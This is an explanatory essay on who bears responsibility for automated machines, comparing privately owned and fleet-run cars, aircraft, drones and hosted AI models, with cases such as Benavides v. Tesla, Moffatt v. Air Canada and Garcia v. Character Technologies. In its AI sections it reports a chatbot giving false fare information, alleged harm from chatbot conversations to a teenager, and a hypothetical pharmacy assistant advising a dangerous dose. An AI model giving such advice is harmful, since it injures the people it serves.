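# Responsibility for AI safety under fleet operation and individual ownership

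## Individual owners, fleets and hosted models: who does what

Responsibility for a machine's safety includes paying for the harm it does, correcting its faults, noticing when it goes wrong and deciding how close to the limit to run it. The owner of a private car has traditionally done or arranged most of this. In a fleet, where one organisation operates many machines and can change them together, most of these jobs pass to companies, though not always to the same one. A similar shift occurs in aviation, from the private pilot to the airline, and in artificial intelligence, from a person running a downloaded model at home to a person sending requests over the internet to a model on a company's servers.

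A Tesla owner using the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software must watch the road for the whole trip, even though the software steers and brakes the car. Tesla has promoted the software to older drivers with a video of a 93-year-old in San Diego, but it also cautions that none of its features can replace an attentive person at the wheel, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. Software also steers and brakes the driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, but their passengers have no part in the driving.

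His position is no longer unusual. Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, according to the state regulator's published data, cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

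### Supervised and unsupervised driving

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the vehicle engineering standards body SAE, sets out the usual scale for classifying such systems, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed. At Level 2 it does both and the driver supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is on, though at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody needs to take over, but the system works only within set conditions. The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels on a single trip.

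Tesla's supervised software is Level 2. The person behind the wheel is responsible for the car at all times, even though some owners leave the software on for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Waymo's system is Level 4, which needs no human driver within set conditions, called its "operational design domain". *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), by the law professors Smith and Wansley, describes this domain as the environment, geography and types of road in which the developer intends the system to work. A Level 4 car that meets something it cannot handle has to bring itself to a safe state, usually by pulling over. Fleets also have remote staff who suggest a path when a car gets stuck. In late 2023, cars run by Cruise, General Motors' now defunct subsidiary, needed such help every four to five miles. Level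 4 therefore still depends on a good deal of human work, done by people who answer to a company and not to the rider.

SAE assigns roles according to the design of the system, regardless of what the person does. A driver who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is still the driver. This keeps the definitions clear, but there is reason to doubt its assumption that people can perform their assigned roles. Brian White, a trial lawyer who handles car crashes, told Osmonbekov that slow reactions or failing eyesight, which might draw someone to the software, also make that person a poor backup for it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, is investigating crashes in which Teslas using the software ran red lights, including whether drivers had enough time to respond.

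Paid supervisors also fail. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the federal findings that Smith and Wansley recount. The safety driver was looking at her phone until about one second before impact.

### Owning, running and controlling the software

All of these cases involve three parties. The developer designs the driving system, aircraft or AI model and can change its design. The operator runs the machines or offers the service from day to day. The end user rides in the system, supervises it or sends it requests. One firm can have two of these roles. Waymo develops its driving software and also runs the taxis in San Francisco, while in Atlanta and Austin it shares operations with Uber. It has bought its cars from Chrysler, Jaguar, Zeekr and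 Hyundai and modified them heavily.

The owner of an old car has almost full control over what it does. The owner of a new Tesla drives it, but the maker rewrites its software remotely and can see some of what happens on the road. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that the company's own data confirmed its driver assistance was engaged when a Tesla crossed a median and killed a man.

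Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, separates ownership from control more than any other car on sale. On 13 November 2026, Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy one for personal use, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Invites Select Customers to Buy Cybercab for Personal Use* (2026). The car costs $29,990 plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month. Under the first purchase agreements, described in *Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026), Tesla decides where the car may drive and can change the boundaries later. It can also disable the car remotely. The owner faces a penalty of at least $50,000 for selling it without permission and generally may not lend it to anyone without riding along. Tesla therefore controls nearly everything that affects whether the car crashes, but the owner must buy the insurance, and it is unclear how the two would divide liability after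 a crash.

Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a US airline has primary responsibility for the airworthiness of its aircraft. A separate rule in the eCFR makes it responsible for operational control, which in practice means authority over whether a flight leaves, continues or stops. The manufacturer controls the design, and an airline needs the aviation authority's approval to make a major alteration. An airline and a robotaxi company both run fleets, but only a robotaxi company that writes its own software can decide by itself to change how every vehicle behaves. Like an airline, the owner or operator of a private aircraft has primary responsibility under the eCFR for keeping it airworthy, which includes complying with airworthiness directives, the authority's binding orders to correct unsafe conditions.

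AI models divide along similar lines. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model. Whoever runs it can alter it, remove its safeguards or keep using a version its developer has since improved, and the developer will usually never know. A hosted model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud firm controls. A deployer, which builds another firm's model into its own product, often sits between the developer and the end user. For example, a travel agency might sell a booking assistant that runs on a hosted model. The agency writes the assistant's instructions and chooses what it may book, but it cannot open the model's files to find out why the assistant gave a customer the wrong visa advice, and the developer may change or withdraw the model on its own schedule.

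The table gives the usual position in each of six cases. The safety margin is the distance kept between normal operation and the point where harm becomes likely.

| Case | Who pays for harm | Who updates | Who sees incidents | Who sets the safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | The driver at fault, through insurance; the maker if a defect caused the crash | The maker for software; the owner arranges repairs | Driver, police and insurer; the maker too if the car is connected | The driver, through speed, distance and the choice to drive at all |
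| Robotaxi | The companies behind the service, in shares that vary | The developer | Developer and operator; regulators through crash reports | The developer, through the software and its permitted conditions; the operator in part |
| Private aircraft | Owner or pilot, through insurance; the maker for a defect | The maker designs the fix; the owner has it fitted | Pilot and mechanic; others if someone reports it | The pilot, through choices about weather, fuel and route |
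| Airline | The airline, through insurance; the maker for a defect | The maker designs the fix; the airline fits it | The airline, through crews, recorders and maintenance; maker and regulator through reports | The airline, above the legal minimum |
| Open-weight model | Whoever runs it, in the first place; the developer's share is unsettled | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it |
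| Hosted model | Unsettled between developer, deployer and end user | The developer | The developer, within its data policies; the deployer for its own customers | The developer; the deployer within the limits it allows |

### The legal and economic terms

The first column depends on four legal ideas. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits the car ahead while reading a text message pays because a careful driver would have been watching the road. In a 2019 policy brief on automated vehicles, UC Davis described American crash law as resting on this idea, with human fault deciding who pays and compulsory insurance helping to ensure that they can. Strict liability applies even to someone who took reasonable care. In many US states, the owner of a dog that bites a visitor pays even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. Product liability falls on the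 maker or seller of a defective product, such as a kettle whose handle comes off, scalding the cook. Finally, an employer is liable for harm its staff do in the course of their work. If a bakery's van driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist while making deliveries, the bakery pays, however well it chose and trained the driver.

A robotaxi fits none of these perfectly, because the rider isn't driving and the software that drives is not an employee. UC Davis left open whether the owner of a robotaxi fleet is more like a taxi company or a car-rental company. A good deal of money depends on the answer, because a federal law, the Graves Amendment, generally shields rental firms that were not themselves at fault from paying for their customers' crashes. The taxi comparison looks better, because a robotaxi rider, unlike a rental customer, never drives.

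The same brief proposed that the manufacturer should pay for an automated vehicle's crashes unless the owner had failed to install a safety update, the person operating it had ignored a request to take over, or someone had used it where the manufacturer prohibited it. Each exception covers something the owner or user controls. The last two would seldom arise in a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel and which Tesla confines to approved areas.

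Economists distinguish care, which is how cautiously someone does a thing, from activity level, which is how much of it they do. A driver who slows down outside a school is taking more care. One who makes two trips a day instead of one doubles the exposure of everyone else on the road, even at the same level of care. An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the noise of a motorcycle at night. People internalise a cost when they bear it themselves and so take it into account in their decisions. Liability and regulation are two ways to make people internalise the harm they cause.

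### Why a few fleets are easier to govern

Smith and Wansley argue that fleets are easier to regulate than individually owned machines, partly for practical reasons. A company can comply with complex rules better than a private motorist can. The cars in a fleet also run copies of the same driving system, apart from version differences, so in a sense they all have the same driver. A regulator can question the company behind that system instead of examining motorists one at a time.

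The rest of the case is political. About 92% of American households have a motor vehicle, and a legislature that raises the cost of driving will hear from them. Insurance requirements show the effect. South Carolina required $10,000 of liability cover in 1963, which Smith and Wansley put at about $230,000 today after medical inflation, but the state now requires only $25,000 for a single injury. California, by contrast, makes a company prove that it can satisfy a $5 million judgment before it may test an automated vehicle. Regulators have also demanded crash reports from these companies that no private motorist has to file.

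The argument has limits, some of which Smith and Wansley acknowledge. Rules that burden only robotaxis push people back towards ordinary cars, which hurts the public if ordinary cars do more harm. Smith and Wansley would therefore impose costs on every mode of travel where possible, and on fleets alone only where it is not. Their proposals cover pollution, congestion, road wear and privacy, but their analysis excludes traffic injuries, so the insurance and reporting rules are better evidence on safety. Large operators can also be politically powerful. When cities and states tried to restrain Uber and Lyft in the 2010s, the companies urged their customers to lobby state representatives, and they won rules of their own in many states. A few robotaxi companies that had replaced much of a city's other transport would have even more leverage.

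Smith and Wansley also expected the opportunity to pass. When they wrote, automated vehicles had been deployed only in fleets, and the Cybercab offer has begun to change that. However many people buy the car, a regulator will still deal with one company to get a software fault corrected, but it will have to deal with the owners if it wants to raise their insurance minimum or restrict their trips.

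## Who pays after a road or air accident

After an ordinary car crash, victims claim first against the careless driver, and against the maker only if a defect helped cause the crash. A robotaxi has no driver, so they have to start with a company. In a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, a private owner was sharing the driving with his car's software, and a jury later had to divide the blame between him and the maker.

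### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home with his Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance switched on when he dropped his phone during a call and bent down to find it, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light in Key Largo at about 62 mph, in a 45 mph zone, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

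There was little doubt that McGee was negligent, and he settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum. To recover damages from Tesla as well, they had to prove that its product was defective. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, describes Florida's two tests for a defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Both tests judge the product by what engineers knew when the maker built it.

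The judge let two complaints about the design go to the jury. One was that drivers could switch Autopilot on where Tesla instructed them not to, such as on roads with stop signs and crossing traffic. The other was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It checked for hands on the wheel by measuring turning force, and some owners defeated this check by wedging an orange into the rim. A driver who ignored the warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until the driver put the car into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the fatal trip. An expert for the victims testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

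In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million: $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee's share would have been about $86 million. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so the victims could not collect McGee's from Tesla and received only what he had agreed to in the settlement. Few private motorists could pay that much, and in 2019 Florida did not require most drivers to carry insurance for injuring other people.

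Tesla owed much more than a third of the losses because the jury also ordered it alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Its total was about $243 million.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee deserved all the blame. She refused in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). They want the court to find for Tesla or order a new trial, and failing that to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's $42.6 million share of the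 compensatory damages, so a limit based on that share would cut the award to about $128 million. A limit based on the full $129 million would change nothing, because the award is 1.6 times that amount. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

In its brief, the Chamber also disputes the finding of a defect. The victims faulted Tesla for leaving out three features: a geofence to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that none of these was standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that adding one safety feature should not oblige a maker to add several more. Some features also add risks. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily and may be hit from behind. The Chamber predicts that firms will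 drop new safety technology if juries punish them for what they left out.

This is partly right. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and a 2019 car could hardly be expected to take over from a driver who was accelerating. But the geofence and the camera were already feasible. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac whose Super Cruise system worked only on mapped, divided highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. This doesn't prove that the same features would have saved Benavides, since people drop their phones in cars with no automation. The victims also had to argue that McGee reached for the phone because he trusted the car, which is why Tesla's marketing mattered. In a 2016 video, the company told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

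Tesla also held much of the evidence. In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" violations, Electrek reported, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims did not exist. A pedestrian hit by an older car can usually make a case from witnesses, skid marks and the police report, but when software does some of the driving, the company being sued holds some of the best evidence.

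One verdict is also not much of a guide to the next case. It was the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash, and Tesla has since settled other cases before trial. *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026) describes a case over a 2023 crash in Arizona, and *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) describes one over a crash into a parked fire truck the same year. A settlement compensates the people who sued but gives later victims no ruling to rely on.

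The facts may also be worse for the victim than in Benavides. A Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, whose family sued both Tesla and the driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal accident investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). The driver and the driver's insurer will probably have to pay most of the claim unless the family persuades a jury that a safe design would have ignored the pedal.

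### Contracts that hand responsibility back

Carmakers also set out responsibility in their own manuals and contracts. Tesla's manual requires drivers to supervise Full Self-Driving. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an essay in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, discusses this requirement alongside Tesla's purchase agreement, which requires arbitration and bars class actions. In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge and jury. A class action lets many customers sue together, which is often the only affordable way to pursue small claims.

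In March 2022, Mercedes-Benz executives told the magazine *Road & Track* that the company would accept legal responsibility for what its cars did under Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that lets drivers look away from the road until the car signals them to take over. In 2023 Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, pointed out that the company had promised only to answer for defects in its product, which the law already required. The promise would not help a victim who could show that the car had driven badly but not that its design was defective.

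The American subscription terms for Drive Pilot, dated March 2024, give the customer even less protection. They hold the driver responsible as the person who must be ready to take over, and they limit Mercedes's liability in negligence, product liability and strict liability claims. The customer's own insurance pays first. The terms also waive subrogation, an insurer's right to recover what it paid on a claim from whoever caused the loss. Like Tesla's agreement, they require arbitration and bar class actions.

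Koopman describes this as a "moral crumple zone" strategy, a phrase from a 2016 paper by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its maker. The Drive Pilot terms fit the description well, because the feature's appeal is that the driver can stop watching. McGee's case fits less well, because he was speeding on a road where Tesla had told him not to use Autopilot, and he had a long record of ignored warnings. It is hard to see his 67% as misplaced blame. A better example would be a supervisor who watches attentively for an hour and then has one second to correct the software's mistake.

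These terms don't bind pedestrians, because a contract can take away the rights only of people who agreed to it. Benavides and Angulo had no contract with Tesla that could have kept them out of court, but an owner hurt by the same fault in the same model might have to go to arbitration. A robotaxi passenger is closer to the owner's position because they accepted the company's terms in an app.

Instructions to the driver can still reduce the compensation an injured pedestrian receives. Tesla's warnings to keep watching the road helped it argue that the fault was McGee's. Each percentage point of fault shifted from Tesla to McGee reduced what the victims could recover from Tesla, the only defendant able to pay, by about $1.3 million.

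### The same crash without a driver

If a robotaxi had run the stop sign in Key Largo, nobody in the car could have been assigned 67% of the blame. The victims would still have had to prove something against the company, and how much they had to prove would have depended on how the court viewed the claim.

If the court treats the company as the driver, the case is short. A careful driver would have stopped at the stop sign, so the video showing that the car did not may be nearly all the proof the victims need. But a court could ask whether the company was careless in testing the software, mapping the junction or monitoring its cars. The victims would then need internal records and an expert who could interpret them. A product liability claim would require still more proof, because under Florida's risk-utility test the victims would have to identify a reasonable alternative design. For software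 that has learned to drive from examples, that could mean a long argument between paid experts. A lawyer may take on such a case for a family that has lost someone, but probably not for a cyclist with a broken wrist.

Passengers may have an easier claim than people outside the car, since many states hold taxi and bus companies to an especially high standard of care towards their passengers. This standard would help only if courts treat robotaxi companies as taxi companies, a question UC Davis left open in its 2019 brief.

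Waymo has voluntarily removed some of this uncertainty. Changing Lanes reports that Waymo acts as the legal operator in every market and accepts liability for how its system drives, even where it shares operations with Uber. The injured person therefore deals only with the company that built the driving system. This is an advantage, but Waymo does not admit fault by accepting the driver's role. It can still argue that the cyclist swerved or that its car did not cause the injury. It could also change the policy for the next city it enters.

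Changing Lanes credits the policy with sparing Waymo a verdict like Tesla's. The policy may have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from two other differences between the companies. By Waymo's own figures, which the newsletter cites, its cars have 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities. Tesla also had to explain to a jury why it called a system that needs a driver "Autopilot", and Waymo has never had to do that.

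A privately owned Cybercab does not fit neatly into either arrangement. A pedestrian hit by one would struggle to show that the owner had driven carelessly, because the car has no steering wheel. Unless the owner had neglected the tyres or done something similar, the pedestrian's claim would be against Tesla, and the owner's insurer would have a strong incentive to direct it there.

Traffic police have the same trouble finding someone to hold responsible. Since 1 July 2026, a California law known as AB 1777 has allowed officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", the law firm Covington (2026) explained. The notice goes to the manufacturer because it is the one that can correct the car's behaviour, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. The company must report the details to the state's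 Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which investigates and decides what correction is needed. If the company can't make the correction, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

A notice carries no fine, as Wheelfront stressed. In a serious case, the threat to the permit makes up for that, since losing the right to operate in California would hurt a robotaxi company far more than any traffic ticket. The department is unlikely to take away a permit over a single rolled stop sign, so the company may pay nothing. A notice by itself also compensates no one. When a human driver breaks a traffic law and injures someone, the violation can be strong evidence of negligence, but it is unclear how much weight a court would give to a notice. The question will matter more as the vehicles get heavier. California's new rules also open its roads to driverless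 trucks weighing 10,001 pounds or more, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

Texas has relied on permits. Under SB 2807, which took full effect on 28 May 2026, a company must certify that its vehicles are registered, have a recording device, comply with federal law and can bring themselves to a safe state. It must also be insured or self-insured, and give emergency services a plan for dealing with its cars. Changing Lanes points out that the law has no express condition on crash liability. In 2017 the state decided that the owner of an automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator, but only for judging whether it obeyed traffic laws. If a family buys a Cybercab and Tesla controls the software, it is unclear which of them owns the system. Britain, by contrast, has divided the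 duties between developer and operator by statute.

### Airlines, private pilots and drones

Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline is liable for a passenger's death or bodily injury on an international trip if an accident on board, or during boarding or leaving, caused it. The passenger does not have to show that anyone was careless. Up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on a basket of currencies), or a little over $200,000, the airline must pay even if it proves that it took every precaution. It can reduce the payment only if the passenger's own fault contributed. Above that sum, the airline must still pay the proven losses unless it shows that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame.

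If a family loses $3 million because a badly made engine part breaks up in flight, the airline owes roughly the first $200,000 whatever the cause. It also owes the other $2.8 million unless it proves that it was not at fault. The family doesn't need to find out which supplier made the part. If the airline pays, the Convention leaves it free to seek compensation from the manufacturer.

The Convention voids any ticket term that would lower these limits. In return, passengers cannot recover punitive damages, and "accident" has a narrow meaning. In 1985 the US Supreme Court, interpreting an earlier treaty with the same wording, ruled against a woman who had lost the hearing in one ear as her plane descended. Because the cabin pressure had changed normally, the court found that there had been no unusual event outside her body and therefore no accident.

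The Convention applies to international journeys, including their domestic legs. Two passengers sitting side by side on a flight from Chicago to Denver can therefore have different rights if one is on the last leg of a trip from Paris and the other is traveling only within the United States. The domestic passenger would normally have to prove negligence under state law. The Convention does not cover people on the ground either.

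Private flying is much closer to private driving. If a pilot takes a friend up in bad weather and both die, the friend's family claims against the pilot's estate and has to show that the pilot was careless. The family may find little to collect, because federal law doesn't require private pilots to carry liability insurance. As with McGee, the natural next step is to look for a defect and a manufacturer to sue.

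The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most claims against the makers of small aircraft and their parts once 18 years have passed since the aircraft's first delivery. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that were not flying a scheduled passenger service at the time of the accident, so it does not protect the maker of an airliner on a scheduled flight. A new part has its own 18-year period. If an aircraft delivered in 1978 crashes in 2026 because of its original fuel valve, a victim's family generally has no claim against the maker. If a mechanic fitted a new valve in 2015, the family can sue that valve's maker until 2033.

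The Act has exceptions, including one for makers that knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or hid information from it. Another covers people who were not aboard, so someone whose house the aircraft hits can still sue over a 50-year-old design, although the pilot's passengers cannot. Tesla's contracts similarly leave bystanders with a claim that the person inside has lost.

Congress passed the law after American production of small aircraft had fallen from almost 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 a year in the early 1990s. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, much as the Chamber now warns of an "innovation tax" on carmakers. Fuel prices, recessions and a large stock of used aircraft also hurt sales, so the collapse only partly supports the argument. Such a limit would also suit connected cars poorly, because Tesla can rewrite an old car's software overnight, while an aircraft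 maker has little control over a machine it sold decades ago.

For drones, the FAA is moving duties from the individual to the organisation. Under its existing rules, Part 107, the remote pilot in command is directly responsible for each flight. In August 2025 the agency proposed new rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, which now require case-by-case waivers, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The operating organisation would have to train its staff, check that they are fit for duty, keep detailed records and protect its systems against cyberattack (DLA Piper, 2025). An operations supervisor would have final authority over fleet safety and would need suitable training or experience but no FAA certificate, according to Drone U's *New FAA Regulations*. A flight coordinator would oversee flights in progress.

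President Trump's executive order of June 2025 set a deadline for the rule, which DroneXL (2026) gives as 1 February 2026 and DLA Piper as 2 April. The FAA missed both dates. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the agency sent its final version to the White House for review on 10 July. The text was not yet public then, and CSIS describes the rule as still under review.

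According to DroneXL, the most contested part of the proposal is the rule on which aircraft must give way when a drone and a crewed aircraft meet at low altitude. Pilots of crewed aircraft have long been able to expect drones to keep clear of them, and the proposal would reverse that in some situations. The rule could determine who pays after a collision, because negligence often depends on who should have yielded. Even if a drone company took on all the training and record-keeping duties, a private pilot could still have to pay for a mid-air collision.

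### Making operators pay as a condition of the permit

Changing Lanes proposes that states refuse a permit to any company that will not accept full liability for crashes while its driving system is in control. The company could recover money from its suppliers later, but the injured person would deal with only one defendant. Because the permit would impose this duty, a company could not use its customer terms to remove it, as Mercedes did. The newsletter argues that Texas could add the condition without a new law. It also sees the rule as a simple test, because a regulator that may be unable to judge the software can still see whether the company is willing to accept liability for it.

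A company's promise to accept full liability is limited evidence that its system is safe. A start-up with few assets can promise to pay for everything because it will be bankrupt before the largest bills arrive, and a rich company can afford to pay for a mediocre system's accidents for years. The promise means something only if enough insurance or capital backs it, as under California's $5 million requirement for testing. "Full liability" also needs a definition, because read literally it would make a robotaxi company pay when a drunk driver hits its stationary car from behind. It would make more sense for the company to be liable for its system's driving as a human driver would be, but not for other people's mistakes.

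Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor raised a different objection in 2012, arguing that strict liability for manufacturers could make automated vehicles uninsurable for smaller firms and entrench the large ones. A large judgment does burden a small fleet more, since $20 million comes to $10,000 a car for a fleet of 2,000 and $200,000 a car for a fleet of 100. Insurance can spread such losses, but insurers want to know how often they will occur. Waymo had logged 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so a newcomer with two million miles has almost no evidence of its fatal crash rate, and its insurer will charge a higher premium for that uncertainty.

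Changing Lanes gives two replies. The first comes from the law professor Bryant Walker Smith. In 1993 the accepted view was that makers could not insure systems such as adaptive cruise control unless the law limited their liability, and over the next 25 years this proved wrong. But cars with those systems had drivers, who paid for most of the crashes. The makers never had to insure the driving itself, which is the liability a robotaxi company would take on.

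The other reply is that small firms can plan for a liability they accept in advance, whereas one verdict like Benavides could destroy them. This is a better argument, but the permit condition alone would not make the liability predictable. A jury would still decide what an injury was worth and could still award punitive damages, which Florida generally does not let a company insure against when the misconduct is its own. An award like the $200 million that makes Benavides frightening to a small company would still be possible.

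The Montreal Convention comes closer to the bargain the newsletter calls for. Airlines accept liability without proof of fault up to a fixed sum and cannot contract out of it, and in exchange they face no punitive damages. Small and large airlines alike buy insurance on those terms. A state could offer robotaxi companies something similar, with quick payment up to a limit and ordinary negligence claims above it. Giving up punitive damages would be harder to defend on the road, where the victim may be a pedestrian rather than a paying passenger. Punitive damages also made up most of what the jury ordered Tesla to pay.

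## Who pays when a hosted AI model causes harm

Suppose an online pharmacy has a customer-service assistant built on another firm's hosted model. A customer with epilepsy tells it that her delivery is late and asks how to make her remaining tablets last longer. The assistant gives her a schedule for halving the dose. She follows it, has a seizure on the stairs and breaks her hip.

Waymo has agreed to take responsibility for how its cars drive, but neither the pharmacy that deployed the model nor the model's developer has made a similar promise. The pharmacy can blame the model, the developer can blame how the pharmacy set it up, and both can say that the customer should have called a pharmacist.

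### The claim against the pharmacy

Her easiest claim is probably against the pharmacy. The best-known precedent is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a few hundred dollars decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after the trip. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people.

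The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. American law has a similar claim for carelessly given information that causes physical injury. The pharmacy owes its customers a duty, the schedule was dangerous, and the customer was hurt because she followed it. The remaining issues are carelessness and whether her reliance was reasonable.

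Air Canada lost on carelessness after offering little defence. It gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and relied on contract terms that it never produced. A better-prepared pharmacy would bring its test records and show that it had instructed the assistant to pass dosing questions to a pharmacist. The pharmacy would have to pay for an employee's careless advice, but if the advice came from software, a court might ask only whether the pharmacy itself had been careless. A pharmacy that had tested the assistant thoroughly could then win. Rivers's remark about "all the information" suggests a stricter rule, but he based his decision on a lack of reasonable care, and other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal.

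Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. Ignoring a label on the tablet box that warned against sudden changes of dose would be harder to excuse, and a court could reduce the customer's compensation for it. If she had asked on her father's behalf and he had fallen, he could in principle sue her, but he would have to show that a careful person would have doubted the answer.

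### Is a chatbot a product?

The developer is harder to hold liable. A negligence claim would require evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently in training or testing the model. A product liability claim would require less of this evidence, but only if the model, or the assistant built on it, counts as a product.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether anyone had done wrong.

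When the companies argued that the app was not a product, the judge distinguished the app's design from the ideas expressed in it. She accepted that the conversations may have harmed Setzer but reasoned that only the alleged design defects made them possible (quoted in Winston & Strawn, 2025). The companies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. She held that they could invoke their users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

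Google's position was the closest to the developer's in the pharmacy example, because Google did not run the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia's claim would have failed if she had alleged only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had published. But she also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied computing power that the app could not exist without.

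A separate aiding-and-abetting claim against Google survived partly because Google had allegedly tailored its services to this one customer instead of offering the same services to the public. By that reasoning, a developer that sells standard access to the public is at less risk from such a claim than one whose engineers helped the pharmacy build its assistant. Either could still face a claim that the model itself was defective.

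In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies were settling several families' suits on undisclosed terms, without admitting liability in the filings. In late February the settlement was still pending while lawyers argued over fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The case produced one trial judge's ruling that product claims against a chatbot can proceed, but no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death.

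The pharmacy's customer could lose because of the distinction between design and ideas, since the advice injured her. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. The court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A dosing schedule that software generates for one patient looks more like a chart than an encyclopedia, though a court could easily disagree.

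### The suits against OpenAI

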